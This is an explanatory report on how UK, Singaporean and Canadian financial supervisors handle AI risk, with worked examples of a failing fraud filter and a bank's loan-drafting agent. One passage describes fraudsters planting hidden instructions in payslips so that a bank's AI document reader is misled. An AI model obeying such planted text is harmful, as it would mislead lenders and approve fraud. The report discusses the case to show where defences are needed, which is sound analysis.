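Suppose a bank's customers make 250,000 card payments an hour on a Saturday, and a machine-learning filter checks each one for fraud. Under the bank's impact tolerance, more than a quarter of card payments may fail for no longer than four hours. At 11:00 the card network changes the format of one data field, which causes the filter to misclassify ordinary purchases as foreign ones and block 80% of all payments until 17:00. The filter blocks 1.2 million payments in total, and the bank exceeds its tolerance by two hours.

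| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | The filter starts blocking 80% of payments |
| 11:10 | An alert shows the jump in blocked payments |
| 13:10 | The fraud team concludes that the filter is wrong |
| 14:10 | The bank finds a manager who may switch it off |
| 17:00 | Engineers finish updating an old set of simple fraud rules, and payments resume |

The fraud team needed two hours because a real wave of fraud would also have led to many blocked payments. All the systems were still running, so a tolerance based on system availability would have shown no disruption.

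The longest delay came from the fallback. If the bank had kept the simple rules up to date and been able to load them in 15 minutes, payments would have resumed at 14:25, within the tolerance.

The bank could also have run without any filter for a while. If one payment in 1,000 is a fraud attempt and the average attempt is £80, the bank would risk about £20,000 an hour. The filter was blocking 200,000 payments an hour, worth £6 million at an average of £30 each. Many customers would have paid some other way, but some would have been unable to pay at a petrol station or a pharmacy. The bank could therefore decide in advance to switch to the simple rules automatically whenever the filter blocks more than, say, 10% of payments for 15 minutes. It should not switch to no filter, because a criminal could then turn the filter off by triggering enough blocks.

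The British rules are easier to apply to this failure than DORA because they concern the interruption of the service, whatever caused it. The bank does not have to decide whether wrong answers compromised the security of an ICT system. The regulators also accept that a firm may be right to exceed its impact tolerance if resuming the service early would do more harm.

Firms choose their own scenarios, which is the weakness of this testing. The FCA suggests several kinds, including corrupted data, unavailable staff and failures of suppliers or technology. A system that runs normally but makes wrong decisions does not clearly fit any of these, so a bank could rehearse the loss of a data centre every year and never discover that its fraud filter was making wrong decisions.

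The rules also do little about a loan model that underestimates defaults in a recession. Lending continues, so there is no disruption to measure.

### The PRA's model risk principles

The PRA published SS1/23, its supervisory statement on model risk management, in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It covers banks, building societies and the largest investment firms if they have permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. It applies to all their models, including those unrelated to capital.

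The five principles would apply to the loan model as follows.

| Principle | What the PRA expects of the bank |
|---|---|
| Identification and classification | List the model and rank it by importance and complexity |
| Governance | Have the board approve the overall approach and make a senior manager responsible |
| Development, implementation and use | Use suitable data, test the model and document its limits |
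| Independent validation | Have people who did not build the model check it before use and afterwards |
| Risk mitigants | Adjust the outputs or restrict the model's use where it has known weaknesses |

The third principle deals most directly with robustness. Under this principle, a bank should test its model on data from a variety of economic conditions and on plausible future scenarios in which borrowers or markets change. It should also look for the point at which the model becomes unreliable. American regulators dropped a similar recommendation in 2026, but a British validator who wants to test a gradient-boosted loan model at 10% unemployment can still cite a supervisor's expectation.

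The PRA's definition of a model is broad enough to cover most AI. A model's output can be qualitative, so a language model that summarises loan files would probably count. The PRA also expects firms to consider applying the relevant model risk principles to important and complex decision rules that are not models, which could include a bank's backup scorecard.

SS1/23 has no separate chapter on AI, but Breeden notes that the PRA included factors relevant to AI. When a bank ranks a model by complexity, for example, it can consider how hard the model is to explain, whether it uses unstructured data such as text, and whether its data or design could be biased. In October 2025 the PRA and the chief risk officers of some of the largest firms discussed how to apply SS1/23's principles to AI. The topics included overfitting, independent validation and monitoring after launch. The Bank of England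 planned to build on the principles during 2026.

SS1/23 is supervisory guidance, but the PRA has not promised, as American regulators have, that it won't criticise banks for non-compliance. If a bank's validation is poor, the PRA can demand a plan to fix it, commission an outside review at the bank's expense or require more capital. It can fine a bank only for breaching a rule, such as the general duty to manage risk effectively. It relied partly on duties of that kind when it fined Citigroup.

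The scope of SS1/23 is harder to defend. It covers banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, which is a convenient dividing line but does not measure how much a bank depends on models. A new digital bank could use machine learning for every lending decision and still be outside the scope because it uses the standard risk weights for its capital, while an older bank with simpler lending models would be inside if it had that permission.

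Models bought from vendors are the main practical difficulty. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports results from the 2026 survey by the Bank and the FCA, which are newer than the figures the FSB used. Only 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of their third-party AI, compared with 77% for systems they had built, and about 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. When asked about governance, 54% said that applying model risk principles to vendors' models was difficult, more than named any other problem.

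Third parties were involved in 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024. The share of all AI systems with that rating fell from 16% to about 7%, so highly material systems involving third parties fell from roughly 6% of the total to 4%. The number of these systems still rose, because firms reported more highly material systems. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems, so these percentages reflect a few large firms more than the whole industry.

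### Critical third parties

A bank has little influence over a supplier that hundreds of other firms also use. In 2021, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, concluded that reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight (HM Treasury, 2024). A 2023 law created that oversight.

The Treasury may designate a supplier as critical only if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The first four designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg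 and three more firms as critical third parties*).

None of the nine is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The four cloud companies sell access to AI models, but oversight covers only the services whose failure could threaten the financial system. Those might not include the language model a bank uses to read documents.

A designated company must follow six fundamental rules, which include acting with skill and care and dealing openly with the regulators. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares these rules to the high-level principles for financial firms. More detailed rules cover testing, incidents and change management. The change management rules could help with silent model updates if the model is part of a service under oversight.

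The regulators can collect information, investigate and give directions. They can also criticise a company publicly and, as a last resort, stop it from serving financial firms, but they have no legal power to fine it. EU overseers can impose daily penalties on companies that withhold information. Supervisors in both the UK and the EU would hesitate to stop a major cloud company from serving financial firms.

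Banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers, including planning how to leave them. Regulatory oversight of cloud providers may also cost those suppliers money. The regulators want views by 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of this oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

### Testing AI on real customers

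The FCA also helps firms test their own AI. In AI Live Testing, which began in autumn 2025, firms with a system close to launch try it on real customers while discussing the risks with the FCA and its technical partner, Advai. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were in the first group. The rules still apply during a trial, and taking part does not count as approval. For experiments at an earlier stage, the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox offers real-world datasets and computing power, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

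Live tests can reveal problems that don't appear in historical data, such as customers phrasing questions in ways the developers didn't expect. Such tests are less useful for a loan model, because a trial of a few months would end before most bad loans had defaulted and would probably not include a recession.

### Attacks made with AI

On 15 May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. It concerns criminals' use of these models against firms, not mistakes by firms' own AI. The authorities judged that the models' cyber capabilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at greater speed and lower cost.

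The authorities want boards to understand the threat and firms to fix more software flaws, and fix them faster, using automation where appropriate. Firms should restrict access to their systems, be able to recover quickly, and know which outside software they use, including open-source components. The authorities also recognise that hurried fixes carry operational risks.

According to a footnote, the statement is "not intended to introduce new expectations". Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) nevertheless treats it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply the existing rules. A bank that ignored it and then suffered such an attack would struggle to argue that the scenario had been implausible. The ECB was more demanding in July, when it asked the largest euro area banks for action plans by a set date.

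The British measures cover the two problems differently.

| Measure | Failure of a firm's own AI | Attack made with AI | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational resilience rules | If it disrupts an important service | If it disrupts an important service | Binding on firms |
| SS1/23 | Yes | No | Supervisory guidance |
| Critical third parties regime | If a designated service is the cause | If it hits a designated service | Binding on suppliers |
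| AI Live Testing | Yes | No | Voluntary |
| Joint statement | No | Yes | No new duties |

Some incidents involve both operational resilience and model risk. A fraudster might use a language model to write thousands of payslips containing hidden instructions for the bank's document reader. The weakness is in how the document reader treats text, so faster patching would not stop the attack.

### The dispute over waiting

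In January 2026 a parliamentary committee accused the authorities of being too passive. In the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), members of Parliament argued that a "wait and see" approach exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. They made three main demands:

- The FCA should publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules and senior managers' responsibilities apply to AI.
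- The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the same date.
- The Bank and the FCA should run stress tests specific to AI, to prepare firms for market shocks that AI might cause.

All three authorities rejected the "wait and see" label, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject Treasury Committee's claims on wait and see approach* (2026). The Treasury replied that firms already had to manage AI risks under existing rules. Breeden pointed to regular surveys, roundtables with firms, and a group of public- and private-sector experts studying supplier concentration and AI-driven contagion in markets. She also said the Financial Policy Committee believed that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that endangered the whole financial system, though the risks could grow rapidly.

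That last point is the best argument for waiting, since rules written for the AI of 2022 would soon have become outdated. It is a weaker argument against stress tests, which do not commit the regulators to any rule. Tests also take time to design, so the regulators would do better to start before the risk is large.

The two sides differed less on stress tests than their tone suggested. The Bank agreed that such tests are valuable and said it was already analysing scenarios for AI's effects on the economy, including markets, to inform its broader stress tests. It is also working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests of the financial system. The Bank and its foreign counterparts are developing simulations of AI trading agents to learn when the agents would all buy or sell together and how changing their goals might prevent this.

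Breeden did not promise a separate AI stress test or give a date for one. The first piece of work is mostly about investment. For example, a bank that has lent heavily to software companies could lose money if AI disrupts their business, even if the bank uses no AI. None of the three pieces of work would show whether several banks' loan models make the same mistakes in a recession. To find that out, supervisors would have to run the models on the same data and compare the errors.

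An industry group that the Bank co-chairs has published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI technology. Firms can use these in their own rehearsals, but both are about attacks, so a bank would still have to write its own version of something like the fraud filter scenario.

The Treasury has since met the second demand in part, for cloud companies but not for AI developers. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the July designations and noted that the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use grows.

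### The Mills Review and after

The FCA's board had also asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030. The Mills Review appeared on 6 July 2026. According to *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026), the review's central judgement is that the present principles are a credible foundation, but supervision cannot continue firm by firm when firms share AI suppliers.

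The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) makes seven recommendations, including better co-ordination across the system, closer monitoring of the move to autonomous models and more capacity for the FCA's testing programmes. In a survey for the review, a fifth of consumers said they would probably use AI that acts by itself within goals they set.

Customers' own AI agents could disrupt a bank without an attack or a failure of the bank's AI. If a million customers used the same savings agent, and it moved £5,000 for each of them to a competitor with a better rate, the bank could lose £5 billion of deposits in an afternoon, even though the agent did what each customer wanted. Testing the bank's own models would not reveal this risk.

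The Mills Review did not lead to a set of AI rules. The Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime remain unchanged, as A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes. In October the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into existing work and planning to test how firms use AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) called for "rapidly scaled AI across the entire sector". Scaling that quickly would give supervisors less time to learn from small failures.

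The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices, on 19 October. It draws on supervision, contacts with industry and the live tests, and meets much of the committee's demand for guidance. It is meant to help firms apply the existing framework, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA also warns about depending too much on AI providers, as O'Hanlon reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). Examples are easier to use than principles, and a bank can compare its own tests with them, but they do not specify how much accuracy its loan model may lose.

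In November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations of technology providers and social media platforms, as well as financial firms, for AI agents. Many of those companies do not need FCA authorisation, so the FCA has far less power over them than over a bank. Mills had recommended securing and adapting the boundary of what the FCA regulates, and in July the FCA planned to review that boundary within three to six months.

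## AI risk guidelines for financial firms in Singapore and Canada

Singapore and Canada have written expectations for financial firms that explicitly address AI, whereas British supervisors rely on existing rules and American ones left generative AI out of their model guidance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines that cover only AI. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, rewrote its guideline on all types of models so that it clearly includes AI. OSFI's guideline will take effect in May 2027, and firms are to meet MAS's guidelines in two steps from October 2027.

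### What MAS found at banks in 2024

MAS began by reviewing, in mid-2024, how banks managed the risks of their AI models, including generative ones. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* lists some of the good practices MAS observed. Banks had updated their existing risk policies to cover AI, set up cross-department forums to oversee it, written principles for its fair and ethical use, and built up their staff's skills.

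The banks were at an early stage with generative AI and mostly used it to help staff rather than to deal with customers. When a supplier disclosed little about its model, some banks compensated with their own tests. Banks also rated their AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they relied on it. MAS included all of these ideas in its guidelines a year later. MAS was collecting good practices, so readers can't tell from its findings how many banks lacked them.

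### The Singapore guidelines

MAS published draft guidelines on AI risk management on 13 November 2025 and the final version on 7 October 2026. Benicia Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on controls over the AI life cycle and on staff and technical capacity apply from 7 October 2028. A bank therefore has to list and rate its AI a year before MAS expects it to meet the testing standards.

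According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*, the draft defines AI as a model, system or use case and excludes tools that only follow rules. This definition covers the bank's loan model but probably not its backup scorecard.

Under the draft, a firm keeps an accurate and current inventory of its AI, including AI from third parties. It then rates each use on three dimensions, which Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) summarises. Impact covers the effects on customers, operations and compliance. Complexity covers how opaque the model is and any problems with its data. Reliance is about how far important decisions depend on it. A bank might rate three of its systems like this:

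| System | Impact | Complexity | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud filter on card payments | High | Medium | High, because nobody reviews each payment |
| Agent that drafts loan decisions | High | High | Medium, if loan officers really check the drafts |
| Chatbot that finds internal policies for staff | Low | High | Low |

The rating determines how strictly the bank applies controls on data, fairness, explanation, human oversight, testing before launch, cyber security, reproducibility, monitoring, changes and suppliers. Werner (2025), in *MAS Unveils Draft AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, expects banks to apply the controls more strictly to AI used in credit decisions, with independent validation, stress tests and human oversight.

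The draft calls for data that reflect the "full range of real-world conditions", which for a loan model would have to include a recession. Before launch, the bank reviews whether it can recover the system after a failure, and some systems also need a "kill switch". If a supplier discloses too little, the bank fills the gaps with "compensatory testing", much as some banks already did in 2024.

MAS is still developing most of its guidance on AI agents. In March 2026 a consortium of 24 financial firms and other partners produced a toolkit with MAS. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026), it includes a handbook on applying risk management to traditional, generative and agentic AI. Lim's *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (2026) reports that MAS and the industry began developing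 a framework of safeguards for agents in July. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for agents, so detailed expectations for the most autonomous systems may come last.

### What the industry wanted changed

According to MAS, respondents to the consultation expressed "strong support" for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. ASIFMA (2026), an Asian trade association with about 150 member firms, supported the approach but objected to many of the details over 13 pages.

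ASIFMA's main objection to the rating was that complexity is a poor guide to risk. A simple model can seriously harm customers while a complex internal tool does no harm, and ASIFMA complained that the draft classed every agent as complex. It is right that the staff chatbot should not need the same checks as the loan agent, but complexity does matter for robustness because a complex system's failures are harder to predict and test for. ASIFMA suggested basing the rating on impact and reliance, then raising or lowering it for complexity, which would take account of both points.

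ASIFMA also wanted full inventory entries only for higher-risk uses, and asked whether several agents running on one underlying system would need separate entries. A short entry for a minor tool makes sense if it gives enough information to check that the tool is minor. For agents, one entry per task would be more useful than one per model, since the same language model can summarise meetings in one department and draft loan decisions in another.

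Several requests were for clearer wording, and two of them matter a good deal for robustness:

- Does "stress testing" mean testing capacity, or testing how the AI behaves under difficult inputs? As with trading algorithms, a system can pass the first kind of test and still make bad decisions.
- When does a firm need a true kill switch, and when would a partial measure do? The firm might slow the system down, send its work to a fallback, or disable one function. A bank could stop its agent from recommending approvals, for example, and still let it extract figures from payslips.

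The largest dispute was over AI from suppliers. ASIFMA wanted the guidelines to cover AI that a firm buys, but not AI that a supplier uses to provide some other service. Its members were already worried about frequent, unannounced changes to third-party products. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that MAS still holds firms accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. This gives a bank a reason to insist on notice of updates in its contracts, but a small insurer is unlikely to get such a clause from a large AI developer.

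The industry got more of what it wanted on timing. The draft allowed 12 months for everything, and ASIFMA asked for a phased schedule with more time for the complex parts. The final guidelines allow 24 months for the life-cycle controls, which cover testing.

### Canada's Guideline E-23

OSFI's *Guideline E-23* defines a model as an application of "theoretical, empirical, judgmental assumptions or statistical techniques", including AI and machine learning, that processes input data to generate results. A model has three components: one that takes in data and assumptions, one that identifies relationships between the inputs, and one that presents the results in a useful form.

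The word "judgmental" makes the Canadian definition broader than Singapore's. The backup scorecard is based on lenders' judgement, so it probably counts as a model in Canada. OSFI would then expect the bank to check the scorecard before needing it, which helps resilience.

The previous version of Guideline E-23, from 2017, applied only to deposit-taking institutions. The new version also covers insurers. Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025) notes that it applies to all models, whatever their purpose and whether the firm built or bought them. According to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, it does not prohibit any modelling approach.

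A firm keeps an inventory of its models and gives each a risk rating. The rating combines quantities, such as the size of the loan portfolio that depends on the model, with judgements about factors such as the model's complexity, autonomy and effects on customers. The firm checks models with higher risk ratings more closely and more often.

People who did not develop the model validate its design and performance before launch, and review it periodically and after significant changes. Once the model is in use, the firm monitors it against preset criteria and decides who has to act when it fails to meet them. This should catch a loan model whose predictions drift as the economy changes, if the bank has chosen a criterion that reveals the drift. AUC alone would not have revealed it for the LendingClub loans, where only calibration got worse.

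E-23 also covers retiring models, which few of the other texts discuss in detail. A firm should have a process for taking a model out of use, and its inventory should include recently retired models. Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with an agent, but the card department still uses the old model's scores to set credit limits. Nobody monitors the old model any more, so its errors can grow unnoticed. Knight Capital's losses came from a function that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier but never removed.

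OSFI consulted on a draft of the guideline from November 2023 to March 2024. After the consultation, it left federally regulated pension plans out of the final version because its mandate for them is different and the industry has other guidance on pension risk. OSFI also added context on how the guideline applies to AI and machine learning, and gave firms 18 months to prepare.

### When a firm departs from a guideline

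Neither guideline is law. In Singapore, departing from one is not an offence and carries no civil penalty, but how well a firm follows MAS's guidelines can affect MAS's assessment of the firm's risk. A poor assessment can lead to closer supervision. MAS can also issue binding notices and directions, and require a firm to hold more capital. It required extra capital from DBS, Singapore's largest bank, after repeated failures of the bank's digital services. By May 2023 the extra capital came to about S$1.6 billion. The failures were unrelated to AI models, but MAS could use the same power if a bank's poor control of AI put its operations at risk.

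OSFI's position is similar. A bank does not break the law by ignoring E-23, but OSFI can rate it as riskier and supervise it more intensively. If OSFI considers a practice unsafe or unsound, it can direct the bank to stop, and a bank that breaches that direction breaks the law. OSFI can also order a bank to hold more capital. Neither supervisor has promised, as American regulators have, that firms will not be criticized for departing from model guidance.

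How strict the two guidelines are in practice will depend on what inspectors accept as enough testing, and there is no record of that yet.

### A loan agent under both texts

Suppose a bank with branches in Singapore and Canada builds an agent on a supplier's language model. The agent reads a loan application, the payslips and the credit report, looks up the bank's lending policy, and drafts a decision with reasons. A loan officer then approves or changes the draft.

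| Stage | MAS (mostly from the draft) | OSFI's E-23 | Test or process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Entry in the AI inventory | Entry in the model inventory | Process |
| Rating | Impact, complexity and reliance | Quantities and judgements, including autonomy | Process |
| Before launch | Evaluation, testing and a review of recoverability | Independent validation | Test |
| Supplier's model | Extra tests if the supplier discloses too little | Covered like the bank's own models | Test |
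| In use | Monitoring, with a way to switch off | Monitoring against preset criteria | Test, on measures the bank chooses |
| Accuracy required | No figure | No figure | |

The agent fits both definitions, and both supervisors would expect the bank to treat it as important. Its rating in Singapore depends partly on the officers. If they accept 99% of the drafts, the agent may be very accurate, or the officers may have stopped reading them. The bank can check by inserting drafts it knows are wrong. Suppose it inserts 100 in a month and the officers catch 60. With 1,000 applications a day and a 3% error rate, the agent makes 30 mistakes a day, and about 12 of them reach customers. A rating that assumed officers would catch nearly every mistake would be too low. Both texts call for human oversight or governance in some form, but neither specifies a test like this.

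Before launch, testers would want to check whether the agent makes the same decision each time it is given the same application. They could run 200 old applications through it five times each. If the decision changes at least once for 12 of them, the outcome for 6% of applicants may depend on chance. ASIFMA told MAS that reproducing an AI system's "results" is not realistic, and asked MAS to focus on whether the process can be audited. That is fair for the wording of a letter but not good enough for a lending decision, because applicants have a strong interest in not being rejected at random.

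Testing the agent on a past recession is harder than testing an ordinary loan model, because the language model's training text probably includes years of writing about that recession. Given an application from mid-2008 by an employee of Lehman Brothers, the agent may recommend rejection because its training text described the company's collapse that September. The agent would look robust in this test, but its training text would contain no such account of the next recession. The bank could remove dates and employers' names, though interest rates or house prices might still reveal the period. Testing on data from the "full range of real-world conditions" can therefore satisfy the wording of MAS's draft and still produce a misleading result.

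A bank needs a fallback in case its supplier's service fails. In Singapore, a separate, binding notice on technology risk limits unscheduled downtime of a critical system to four hours in any 12 months. An AI loan agent might not count as critical, since loan officers can make decisions without it for a day. The limit also covers only downtime, so an agent that drafted bad decisions for a month without interruption would not breach it.

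Both supervisors require testing but let the bank decide what to test and what counts as a pass. OSFI's guideline probably also covers the scorecard that would replace the agent, while MAS's draft goes further on what to do about a supplier that discloses too little.

### The Canadian forum on AI and financial stability

Even good tests of one agent cannot show what would happen if most lenders used the same language model. OSFI, the Bank of Canada, the Global Risk Institute and Canada's finance ministry discussed that question in October 2025, at the third of four workshops in a forum on AI. More than 50 people from firms, public authorities and universities took part. OSFI's *FIFAI II* reports that most participants thought AI could increase risks to financial stability if nobody acted to reduce them.

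Participants could pick two answers when asked what contributed most to systemic risk. Autonomous AI that influences markets was chosen by 44%, and the concentration of suppliers by 32%. The difference is only about six people, so the ranking means little.

When asked about suppliers, 52% supported new legislation to regulate AI service providers, 44% chose common testing and certification, and only 27% wanted to shift models to alternative suppliers. Participants generally thought that firms should choose their own suppliers, and that requiring them to diversify would not work well with so few available. They urged Canada to consider powers over critical suppliers and named the British regime as a possible model. Common testing could help with the loan agent. If one body tested each new version of a language model on the same set of financial documents, hundreds of banks would not have to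 discover the same fault separately.

Participants compared the danger of AI agents to that of a rogue trader and suggested similar controls. Each agent should have its own digital identity, and firms should decide which actions need a person's approval. If one agent supervises another, the two should run on different models. This last suggestion is sensible and inexpensive. If a bank used a second agent on the same model to check the loan agent's drafts, both might misread year-to-date income as monthly income, and the checker would confirm the mistake.

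Some participants did not expect AI to make markets more volatile. They pointed out that Canadian firms have built their own trading models, which should make them less likely to act alike, and that existing controls already limit herding.

Some participants thought the biggest shock would come from borrowers losing their jobs to AI, which would hurt banks whether or not they used AI themselves. They noted that an economy in which some people and companies flourish while others decline is bad for lenders. Borrowers who do well still repay only what they owe, so they do little to offset defaults among the rest. Suppose 20 of a bank's 1,000 borrowers (2%) default in a normal year, and AI then helps half of the borrowers and harms the other half. Even if nobody in the first half defaults, the bank avoids only ten defaults. If the default rate in the second half rises to 8%, the bank has 40 defaults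 in total, twice as many as before.

Such a shift would also be hard for a loan model to handle, because it might affect office workers whose good salaries and spotless payment histories make them look safe in past data. Participants recommended stress tests that include the economic effects of AI, and better data sharing between government and industry on job losses.

Another common view in the discussions was that "the biggest risk is not doing enough" with AI, partly because firms need it to defend themselves against criminals who use it. Peter Routledge, who heads OSFI, asked firms whether they were hiding behind incrementalism and waiting for a regulator to propose something. A supervisor can reasonably encourage AI use and insist on validation, but a bank's validators may find it harder to delay a launch when the head of OSFI is questioning whether firms are too cautious.
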